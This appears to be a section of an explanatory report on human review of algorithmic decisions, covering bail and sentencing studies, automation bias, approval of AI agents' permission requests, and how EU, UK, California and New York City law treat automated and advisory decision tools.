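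On this evidence, decisions were better when judges had the last word than they would have been under the tool alone, and the tool did not improve on the judges' own decisions. Part of the tool's poor performance may come from the formula that turned scores into recommendations. It recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, compared with the judges' 25 per cent, and officials could have made it more lenient without changing the scores. The judges also had information that the formula lacked.

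The results are provisional because they cover only about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. A version of the framework behind them, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), has since passed peer review. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the trial's data to simulate judges who respond to the PSA in different ways. A trial of this kind measures a tool's effect when particular judges use it, so a county whose judges follow scores more closely could get a different result.

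### Why overrides alone prove little

Human reviewers can make a tool's results worse by overriding it, although agencies often cite overrides as evidence that human review works. Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no recommendations in 100 cases and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer overrides ten of the 100 recommendations. The tool was wrong in four of those ten cases and right in the other six, so her overrides correct four errors and introduce six. The total number of errors rises from 20 to 22.

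She is twice as good as chance at spotting the tool's mistakes. If she had picked ten cases at random, she would on average have found only two mistakes, and the total would have risen to 26. But each case has only two possible answers, so overriding a correct one adds a mistake, and the total falls only if more than half of her overrides are right.

This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose all ten overrides released people whom the tool would have detained. Four would have been jailed needlessly, and the other six missed a court date. If needless detention is twice as bad as a missed court date, the overrides prevented harm equal to eight missed dates and caused six, so they were worthwhile even though they increased the number of errors.

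A low override rate is also weak evidence of how good a reviewer is. A reviewer who correctly overrides three cases reduces the errors from 20 to 17, while one who never opens the files and overrides nothing leaves them at 20. To judge a reviewer, an agency has to check a sample of her decisions, including those where she agreed with the tool, against later outcomes or an independent assessment.

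### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, perhaps because it came from a machine or because they trust their own experience more. If a tool is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and an unaided official is wrong in 30, she will make ten more mistakes by ignoring the tool than by always following it. She would make the fewest mistakes by overruling the tool only when it is wrong, but she would have to be able to recognize those cases.

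Some people can tell when a score is wrong, at least part of the time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and used a risk score to help decide whether the agency should investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the tool display the wrong score, which gave the researchers a natural test. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They also had the caller's account, which could contradict the score.

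The study is good evidence that people don't simply obey scores. They overrode the tool's errors more often than chance would predict. As the arithmetic above suggests, that alone doesn't show that the overrides improved the results overall.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023 as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. In all three experiments, including the third with 1,345 civil servants, participants deferred to the algorithm no more than to the expert, though people may still follow bad advice from either.

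Several conditions make automation bias more likely. The officer with seven minutes for a twenty-minute file has little choice but to accept the recommendation. A reviewer who sees only the score, unlike the Allegheny screeners, has nothing to check it against. Managers can also discourage disagreement, as when Dutch probation staff were told that their own judgment was no better than a coin toss. Extra work for each override also discourages disagreement.

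People are more likely to ignore good advice when it conflicts with their goals, as in Virginia, or when they can't act on it because there are no treatment places. They may also doubt that the tool is legitimate. Scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine both their own legitimacy and that of the officials who use them, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of judges who make pretrial release decisions. A 2016 review of more than 1,500 bail decisions in Chicago found that judges went against the tool 85 per cent of the time. They required bail from 98 per cent of suspects charged with gun possession, though the tool recommended it in only about 5 per cent of such cases.

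The same person can make both mistakes. A judge who expects newspapers to blame her for a release that goes wrong has a reason to accept every "high risk" score and ignore many "low risk" ones. Her overall rate of agreement with the scores might look normal, but her errors would mostly be detaining people she could safely have released.

### Who gets the exceptions

Human discretion can make a system fairer or less fair, depending on who benefits from that discretion. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that Virginia's risk-scoring tool changed racial disparities in sentencing across the state, though they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Judges had sentenced Black defendants more harshly even without the tool. But disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average,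 and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black defendants all have high scores and that judges make exceptions for 30 of the white defendants and 15 of the Black ones. Both groups received the same recommendations, so the disparity comes from the judges' exceptions. If an agency reported only that judges had softened 45 harsh recommendations, its report would be accurate and sound reassuring, but it would hide the disparity.

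Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for a similar pattern, *selective adherence*, in which people follow advice when it fits a stereotype and discount it when it doesn't. In their second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction that matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but the experiment didn't test it, and nobody knows how long such an effect would last.

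In Dane County, by contrast, the tool alone would have been especially harsh on non-white people, and the judges' discretion spared many of them from needless bail. This case and that of Virginia's young offenders are the best evidence here that human discretion can protect people, but neither supports a general rule, because the protection depended on what these judges knew and valued.

### Advice from language models

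Most of this evidence concerns simple scores. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of experiments on people working with AI, pooled 106 studies published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. These losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. When the person was better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

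The pattern makes sense if people are only moderately good at telling when to trust the advice. It may also become more common as AI improves. A reviewer might catch half of a tool's mistakes and wrongly override 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the tool gets 20 cases out of 100 wrong, she corrects ten and spoils four, which reduces the errors from 20 to 14. If a better version gets only four wrong and she reviews it at the same rates, she corrects two and spoils about five, which raises the errors from four to about seven.

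Newer experiments with *large language models*, the kind of AI behind chatbots, partly support the review. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, fifty American doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, not significantly different from the 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, so some of the doctors who could consult it must have missed or rejected good advice. However, written cases leave out much of what a doctor does.

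A 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, found the opposite problem. All 44 doctors had taken a course on using AI. One group received sound advice from a language model on six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored about 85 per cent and the second about 73 per cent, so the training had not fully protected doctors from bad advice. The trial was small, and its planted errors may have been easier or harder to spot than real ones.

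Newer models have since overtaken the ones used in both trials. Better models will give bad advice less often, but people won't necessarily get better at noticing it. A doctor who sees one serious error a month has little practice at finding them and good reason to expect the next answer to be right. Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, review earlier research on what affects people's reliance on language models, including the difficulty of the task, the user's trust and mood, the model's transparency, and whether the user has to account for the decision. They also warn that presenting a model as human-like can lead people to overestimate it. A language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, which may make the answer more persuasive than a risk score that comes without reasons.

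A language model also can't use information it isn't given. Ben-Michael and colleagues used Llama 3, an open model from 2024, to make the Dane County bail decisions from the same facts that the PSA uses. Like the PSA, it would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judges did. A current model might do better, but it still couldn't consider a police officer's account that wasn't in its input.

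### Approving what an AI agent does

An *AI agent* is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask the user for permission before certain steps, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale of automation. A judge might consider one recommendation per hearing, but an agent's user may see dozens of requests in an hour, most of them harmless.

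Anthropic, which makes the programming agent Claude Code, reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. This could mean that they were hardly reading the requests, or that nearly all the requests were fine. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the user approves 93 per cent and refuses the other 70. She may catch all ten harmful requests if she reads carefully, but about nine of them will go through if she refuses at random.

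*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the agent run without asking for permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

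That may be a sensible use of their attention. Someone who has clicked "yes" 200 times is unlikely to read request 201 closely, and she may notice more if she follows the work as a whole. But she can interrupt only what she notices in time. Deleting a file or sending a message takes an instant, and interrupting afterwards won't undo it. Requests that look harmless individually can also be harmful in sequence. A user might reasonably approve a request to read a folder of customer records and another to upload a report, without realising that the report contains the records.

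Anthropic's figures show that users do intervene, but not whether they stop the right actions. Anthropic is also reporting on its own product, and the figures mostly concern programming, where users can often test the result and restore an earlier version. Checking and reversing an agent's work is harder once it has sent out benefit refusals.

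## How much human involvement stops a decision from counting as automated in law?

Several laws give people extra rights when no human took a real part in a decision about them. An organisation can avoid the duties that come with these rights by involving a person, so courts and regulators have to decide how much that person must do. In the EU, the UK and California, merely confirming the software's answers is probably not enough. But the three laws use different tests, and the consequences of failing them differ even more.

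One example can illustrate all the tests. A large employer buys software that scores job applications from 0 to 100 and recommends rejecting everyone below 60. A clerk formally makes every decision, because she has to approve each result before the applicant hears anything. She approves 200 scores a day and has never changed one, although her screen has a button for doing so and nobody has told her not to use it.

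Suppose a clerk reviews the scores that software gives to 200 applications in a seven-hour day, which leaves her about two minutes for each. One day without a change would be weak evidence that she isn't checking, because a careful reviewer who disagrees with one score in 1,000 has an 82 per cent chance of getting through 200 without changing any. But over a working year of 220 days, that reviewer would see 44,000 scores and change 44 on average. If the clerk has changed none in a year, either the software almost never makes a mistake that she could spot, or she isn't really checking.

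### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that rest "solely on automated processing", with or without profiling, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), there were similar rules before the GDPR. A French law of 1978 barred courts from relying solely on automated processing when they assessed someone's behaviour, and an EU directive of 1995 turned this into a general right.

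The article applies only if three conditions are met. The first is that there must be a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, but under recital 71, part of its explanatory preamble, a decision can include "a measure". The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The employer's rejections clearly qualify as decisions.

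The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. Under EU regulators' 2017 guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is meaningful, "not a token review", so an employer can't escape the article by hiring someone to click a button. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes a similar warning from the ICO, made when the GDPR still applied in the UK, that decisions may effectively be solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The ICO also wanted reviewers to have the authority to override the system and to feel confident that nobody would penalise them for it.

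Under that warning, routine agreement justifies an investigation but does not prove wrongdoing. The clerk's employer could respond with notes showing what she looked at in each file, but it would have no answer if its only record were 44,000 approvals timestamped two minutes apart.

Finally, the decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a social benefit or cancelling a contract changes someone's legal position. Losing a job opportunity or a source of income doesn't always do that, but it can matter just as much. Rijo connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine on Uber. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* apparently describes the same case without naming the company. A platform's software deactivated people's accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, without any human assessing the cases. The company can still appeal.

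If all three conditions hold, the organisation may automate the decision only if automation is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person gives explicit consent. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion.

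LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, distinguishes human review that determines whether a decision is solely automated from review that the law requires as a safeguard. The clerk's approval is meant to keep the decision from being solely automated, so it has to happen before the rejection and in every case. A manager who looks again after an applicant complains provides the safeguard, but the original decision was still solely automated.

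### The SCHUFA ruling

A lender can truthfully say that its staff decide every application, even when a credit agency's score nearly always determines the answer. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan by comparing them with a group of people with similar characteristics and known behaviour. Its scores are therefore data-driven in the sense used here, and a computer produces them.

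In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its business customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more. OQ then sued in the Wiesbaden court, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

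The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court found that all three conditions were met. "Decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was automated profiling. The score affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden judges had found that the bank almost always refused consumers whose scores were too low.

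The court also reasoned that if the score were only a preparation for the lender's decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the information that people can demand about automated decisions. The lender might owe it to her but generally wouldn't have it, because SCHUFA kept its method secret. By treating the score itself as a decision, the court put the duty on SCHUFA, which had the information.

This weakens the claim that a human decided, but doesn't contradict it. The court did not find that the lender's staff had failed to think about OQ's application. SCHUFA's score and the lender's decision are separate decisions, so the score can be solely automated even if a loan officer considered the application carefully, and SCHUFA couldn't rely on that officer's involvement.

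Under the ruling, whether a credit score counts as an automated decision depends on how the lender uses it. Suppose SCHUFA sends the same low score to two banks. The first refuses 98 out of 100 applicants with that score, while officers at the second read each file and refuse 55. The score is probably an automated decision when the first bank uses it and may not be when the second does, although SCHUFA made the same calculation both times. That makes sense if the aim is to protect applicants, since the use of a score harms them, rather than its calculation. But it is awkward for SCHUFA, which has to know how its customers work to know its own duties.

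"Draws strongly" also has no numerical threshold, and a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that people relied on the tool. In the Dane County bail trial, judges agreed with the tool about 70 per cent of the time even when they couldn't see its recommendation. A bank's officers might likewise have refused most low-scoring applicants without seeing the score. The Wiesbaden judges found that the score normally determined whether the lender would offer a contract, which goes further than a count of refusals. A court without such a finding would need some evidence of what the officers do when the rest of the file supports a different decision from the score.

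The ruling matters most to the clerk's employer if an outside vendor calculates the scores. The vendor might then be making an automated decision about each applicant, since the employer has followed every score it received. The CJEU was ruling on credit scores, but its reading of "decision" isn't specific to lending, and recital 71 mentions recruitment alongside credit. If the employer built its own model, the argument about a gap between two companies no longer applies, because one company has both the method and the final decision. A court would then have to decide directly whether the clerk's review was only a token one.

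The CJEU left the German court to check whether national law authorised credit scores with proper safeguards, so it did not ban them itself. It noted that the German court had serious doubts about this. It also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can break even if nobody complains, and most applicants would never know that they had grounds to complain.

### What the applicant can find out

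Whether a decision counts as automated also affects how much a person can learn about it. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The CJEU interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as too great a risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight. It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. The Austrian judges therefore suspected that the agency's explanation didn't describe the assessment that had led to the refusal.

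The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because few people could use either to challenge the result. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

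Such an explanation to the gardener who wanted £12,000 for a van might read: "We estimated a 12 per cent risk of non-payment. With an income of £2,400 a month instead of £2,100, the estimate would have been 9 per cent, and we would have recommended the loan." She could then point to the maintenance contract she has just signed. She still couldn't detect an error like the wrong weight for drugs in the Dutch probation software, because the explanation doesn't show how the model weighs the other facts.

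Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company can't refuse access on that ground alone and must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which balances the company's interests against the applicant's. The GDPR did not permit an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. Eric Loomis had no comparable procedure in Wisconsin, where the justices upheld his sentence without learning the weights.

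Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

The GDPR requires meaningful information about the logic involved "at least" for solely automated decisions under Article 22, so an applicant whose file got a careful human review may have a weaker claim to it. That is reasonable if the reviewer can explain her own reasons, but less so if she relied mostly on a score she doesn't understand. The SCHUFA ruling partly addresses this by treating the score itself as a decision, but only where someone draws strongly on it.

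### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut the cost of complying with EU digital law. The proposal would restate Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also make the contract exception easier to use. A bank, for example, could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

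One officer could read the bank's 1,000 loan applications in nearly seventeen working days. On a strict reading of the present rule, automation isn't necessary, because the bank could hire more officers. Under the proposed wording, that option would no longer rule out the exception. The proposal doesn't define how much an officer has to do before a decision stops being solely automated, so the clerk's position would remain as uncertain as it is now.

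None of this is law yet. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the GDPR changes (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The EU has already adopted a separate part of the package on AI (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*), but that part didn't amend Article 22.

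### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles don't apply to earlier decisions.

Article 22A writes into law how regulators had already interpreted "solely". A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The Act thus connects whether a decision is automated with whether it is data-driven. The more a decision rests on a computer's assessment of a person, the more closely those applying the test must examine what the human reviewer added.

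The consequences changed more than the test. An organisation in the UK no longer needs a contract, a law or the person's consent before it automates an ordinary significant decision. The ICO describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", in words that Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes. The organisation must:

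- give the person information about the decision;
- let her make representations about it;
- let her obtain human intervention;
- let her contest it.

Restrictions remain for sensitive data. If the employer's software used information about an applicant's illness, the employer would need either her explicit consent or both a strong public-interest ground and a contract or legal authority. An organisation also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a set of public-interest purposes that the law approves in advance, to make solely automated decisions.

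Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill* that, except where sensitive data is involved, the change took away people's existing right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. The government's approach has some merit, since it is hard to see why a firm should need special permission to approve someone's loan in seconds. But the safeguards mostly help people who use them. If 100 applicants are wrongly rejected and only five contest the decision, a perfect appeals system corrects five rejections. A prohibition would at least have required the firm to justify automating the other 95.

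The Act also lets ministers make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, on whether human involvement in certain kinds of case counts as meaningful. A minister could use this power to rule out approvals by people who never see the file, or to treat a quick approval as sufficient.

### What the ICO expects of a reviewer

The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), sets out how the regulator currently understands the test. The ICO published it for consultation on 31 March. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO expected to finish the guidance that summer, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not due before 2027.

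Under the draft, a reviewer must be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it. She needs enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks. She must also consider the data behind the result and complete her review before the decision takes effect. In the ICO's example, software flags an employee, and an HR manager reviews the employee's clocking-in records before deciding to issue a warning for lateness. The ICO counts the manager's review as meaningful.

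Other kinds of human work don't count. Designing the system happens too early to affect any one person's case, and typing in the facts isn't enough if the system then makes the decision. The branch bank described earlier would be making solely automated decisions, because its clerk has to follow the answer on the screen.

An organisation also cannot rely on spot checks. The reviewer has to meet the criteria for every decision, since a decision that nobody checked had no human involvement. If the employer's clerk studied ten applications closely every day and approved the other 190 unread, those 190 decisions would still count as automated.

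The draft is less convincing on what counts as a decision. It requires some evaluation or analysis of personal information, so it excludes systems that simply apply a rule set by a person, such as a website that accepts only certain payment cards. This fits the IAPP article's distinction between making decisions and executing them, but not the EU regulators' example of an automated speeding fine or Saxony's view of recruitment filters. It is also hard to reconcile with the draft's own list of decisions with legal effects, which includes tax assessments, penalties and refusals of benefits. Many of these follow fixed rules. A program that rejects every claimant above an income limit could fall outside the provisions because it is too simple, even though no human looked at the claim.

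The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes a warning to recruiters in which the ICO said its evidence suggests employers have fewer safeguards in place than the law requires.

The Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision therefore falls outside the category even if an officer had that opportunity and never used it. This test depends only on formal power, and Parliament appears to have deliberately chosen a different one for everyone else.

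### California

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must start complying on 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces a person if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. The rules set conditions for what counts as human involvement, which makes this category broader than it sounds.

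The person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to change the result based on her analysis. These requirements are more concrete than "meaningful" and closer to a checklist. An employer can find out fairly easily whether its clerk opens the application as well as the score, but it is harder to establish whether she analysed what she saw.

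In California, a business that uses automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must tell people beforehand and in many cases let them opt out. California's approach is closer to the UK's than the EU's because it allows automation and gives people ways to respond.

In September 2026 the state also adopted a law against letting AI alone decide to fire a worker. The effect of any such rule depends on what a manager must do for the decision to count as hers. If clicking to approve is enough, an employer can comply without changing how it chooses whom to dismiss, a weakness that Virginia's sentencing statute shares.

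### The clerk under each test

The clerk has the authority to change a score, or at least nobody has denied it to her, but her record suggests that she does not routinely examine the applications.

| Test | What keeps a decision outside the category | Likely result for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the employer's rejection | A review that is more than a token | Solely automated, so the employer needs an exception |
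| GDPR, an outside vendor's score | An employer that doesn't draw strongly on the score | The score is probably an automated decision too |
| UK, general rule | Meaningful involvement in each decision | Solely automated, but allowed with safeguards |
| UK, intelligence services | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence | Not entirely automated |
| California privacy rules | Understanding, analysis of the output and other information, and authority | The technology has probably replaced her |

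These results are likely, not certain, because none of the tests sets a minimum number of changes. The employer's best argument is that the clerk reads every application and the software is good. Two minutes may be enough to check whether a candidate for a driving job has a licence. If every score concerned a requirement that simple, even 44,000 approvals might reflect real agreement.

The employer could test this by adding twenty applications with obviously wrong scores to her queue over a month, and correcting them before anyone received an answer. If she catches eighteen, it becomes believable that she also reviewed the scores she agreed with. If she approves all twenty, it is hard to call her involvement meaningful, whatever authority her contract gives her. The test would be better evidence than a quota of changes, which she could meet by altering one score a day at random.

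Fixing the problem takes time that the employer may not want to pay for. Suppose the clerk spends ten minutes on each of the thirty applications closest to the cut-off. That uses five hours and leaves her two hours for the other 170, or about 42 seconds each. The thirty decisions now have meaningful human involvement. Under the ICO's draft, the other 170 decisions are still solely automated if she only glances at the applications, so those applicants are entitled to the safeguards.

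In the UK, the employer might do better to stop asking her to approve those 170. The law allows it to automate them, and she could spend the two hours on applicants who contest their results. With three challenges a day, she would have forty minutes for each. Her work would then change some outcomes, but only for people who knew they could object. An employer in the EU would first need to find an exception in Article 22.

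## Should laws on automated decisions cover tools that only advise?

An employer in the EU can keep its hiring decisions from falling under Article 22 of the GDPR by giving a clerk enough time and authority to review each application properly. The software still scores every applicant, and an error in the scores may still keep some of them from getting a job. Other lawmakers have therefore tried to regulate the software itself, whether or not a person makes the final decision. But almost every office decision now involves some software, so a law that covers all of it would apply to calculators as well as risk-scoring tools.

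### New York City and the spreadsheet

New York's city council first considered a bill requiring city agencies to publish the source code of their automated decision systems. Greyerbiehl (2019), in *Automated Decision System Task Force*, recounts that the mayor's administration raised concerns about the agencies' contracts with software vendors. The council dropped the requirement and in December 2017 passed a bill that set up a task force instead. The bill became Local Law 49 in January 2018 without the mayor's signature.

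The law defined an automated decision system as a computerised implementation of an algorithm "used to make or assist in making decisions". The definition listed machine learning as one example of a technique but did not require it. The task force had to deal with systems that agencies used for rules, policies or actions affecting the public. Because of the word "assist", these included both a program that rejects a claim by itself and a fraud score that a clerk reads before ruling on one.

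The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) describes staff who type figures into a spreadsheet, add them up with a formula and look at the total. On a literal reading of the definition, they might be using an automated decision system. Suppose a caseworker totals a claimant's wages from four payslips and compares the sum with an income limit. Nothing in the definition excludes her spreadsheet, because it is computerised, addition is an algorithm, and the total helps her make a decision that affects a member of the public.

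Some members wanted to keep the definition broad, because a narrower one might leave out tools that deserved scrutiny. Others thought a broad definition would distract the city from the tools the council had in mind and make the recommendations impossible to carry out. Members proposed alternatives over many months but did not agree on one.

Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021), in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, add that the city was reluctant to provide data on the systems it was using, which kept the debate abstract. Some members had asked to review real examples. Others replied that examples were hard to identify under such a broad definition, and they also had legal and privacy concerns. The members therefore had trouble settling either the definition or the examples, because each depended on the other. They eventually reviewed four examples, from the transport, police,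 education and fire departments.

In the end, the task force kept the definition and proposed criteria for deciding which systems needed attention first. These included whether a tool helps make a decision or is only exploratory, whether it uses machine learning or personal information, how easy it is to explain, and how serious and lasting its effects are. A new city office would turn the criteria into guidelines. The civil liberties group NYCLU (2020) complained that the report gave New Yorkers little information about the systems in use, and joined other critics in publishing a "shadow report". MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that one member also criticised the work publicly.

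The criteria are sensible, but they leave the disagreement unresolved. An official who rates her own agency's spreadsheet as low priority is making the same judgment that the members could not agree on.

A later New York City law, passed in 2022, required agencies to report their "algorithmic tools" every year. It kept the word "assist" but exempted tools for basic computerised processes, such as calculators and spreadsheets. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees, uses the same definition.

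Exempting a type of software is risky, because even a spreadsheet can do serious harm. Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, cites a lawsuit in Idaho over an Excel formula that officials had used to cut Medicaid benefits by 20 or 30 per cent for 3,600 people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. A court eventually found the cuts unconstitutional. The caseworker's payslip total could be calculated in the same program, but anybody can check that total against four payslips, while the claimants in Idaho lost care because of a formula they had not seen.

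### Two definitions for two kinds of law

Rashida Richardson, a law professor who co-wrote the shadow report, argues that the definition should depend on the law's purpose. She favors a broad definition for laws that order a study or an inventory, because nobody yet knows where the problems are, and a narrower one for laws that ban tools or impose audits, because complying with them is expensive. By her reasoning, the city's 2026 study should have used the broad definition.

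Both of her definitions have four parts, which cover the system's form, its role in government, the operations it performs and what it affects.

| | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Any tool, method, model or formula designed with or using computation | Systems, software or processes that use computation |
| Role | Automates, analyses, aids, augments or replaces government decisions | Aids or replaces government decisions |
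| Operations | Twenty-five, from predicting and ranking to listing and calculating | Predicting, classifying, optimising, identifying, recommending |
| Effects | Opportunities, access, liberties, safety, rights, needs, behaviour, residence or status | Opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety |

Even the narrow definition covers tools that only advise, because a tool only has to "aid" a decision to qualify. It is narrower mainly because it lists fewer operations and effects. Richardson avoids technical terms such as "linear regression" because judges and the public may not understand them and the techniques will change. She also insists that "computation" can be done in a spreadsheet or on paper, as with some risk assessments that courts use before trial.

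She tests the narrow definition on two kinds of system that officials often describe as only providing information. One is the value-added model, which rates teachers by their pupils' test results. In one version, a statistical model predicts how much a class will improve, and the teacher's score is the difference between the actual and predicted gains. Suppose a class is predicted to gain 10 points but gains 13. If the differences for the district's teachers have a standard deviation of 2, this teacher is 1.5 standard deviations above zero. The usual cut-off is one, so the teacher is rated "effective".

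School officials then use the ratings in decisions about tenure, pay and dismissal. Richardson cites research finding that teachers rated effective in one year had a 25 to 59 per cent chance of an "ineffective" rating the next. She also reports evidence that administrators changed their other assessments of teachers to match the model's ratings. If so, a principal's own opinion was not an independent check on the rating, even though she signed the decision. The model meets the definition because it classifies people, aids government decisions and affects teachers' jobs.

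Her other example is the gang database, where police record suspected gang members. Prosecutors and other officials use it too, and an entry can affect someone's housing, job or immigration case. Under an earlier policy in Providence, Rhode Island, officers scored people on fourteen weighted criteria and added anyone with ten points or more. Admitting membership was worth ten points by itself. An officer could add up the points in her head, much as the scorer at Joliet did, although the Providence points came from a written policy and Burgess took his from parole records. For Richardson, the database counts wherever the points come from, because it identifies and classifies people and affects their liberty.

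That is a strong case for regulating gang databases, but it also shows how heavily the definition relies on its fourth part. Any database classifies, as Richardson acknowledges, and almost any government record can aid a decision. A police force's list of registered gun owners would probably qualify too. Whether that is a fault in the definition depends on what the law then requires of the police.

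The definition needs exemptions, and Richardson prefers to base them on how a tool is used. She would exempt spam filters, although they compute and classify, because agencies do not use them to make decisions about the public. A filter might wrongly block an important message, but she considers the link to any government action too speculative. The link might be less speculative for a claimant whose medical evidence went to the junk folder, though an ordinary right of appeal would probably help him more than an audit of the filter.

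Richardson would not give accounting software a general exemption. A program that records payments is harmless enough, but larger packages can also help officials decide whom to lay off, which contractor to hire or which services to cut. Richardson would have policymakers examine how each agency uses its software. This is more accurate than exempting products by name, but it takes longer, and an agency can't know in advance whether the law applies to it.

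### The case for each side

Advice can change outcomes even when the person who receives it is free to ignore it. Virginia's judges could disregard the sentencing worksheet, yet its recommendations still affected who went to prison or jail. A law that covered only decisions made without a human would miss this effect. Agencies could also avoid it easily. If a program refuses 500 claims a day, the agency could hire an official to sign all 500, and the claimants would be no better off.

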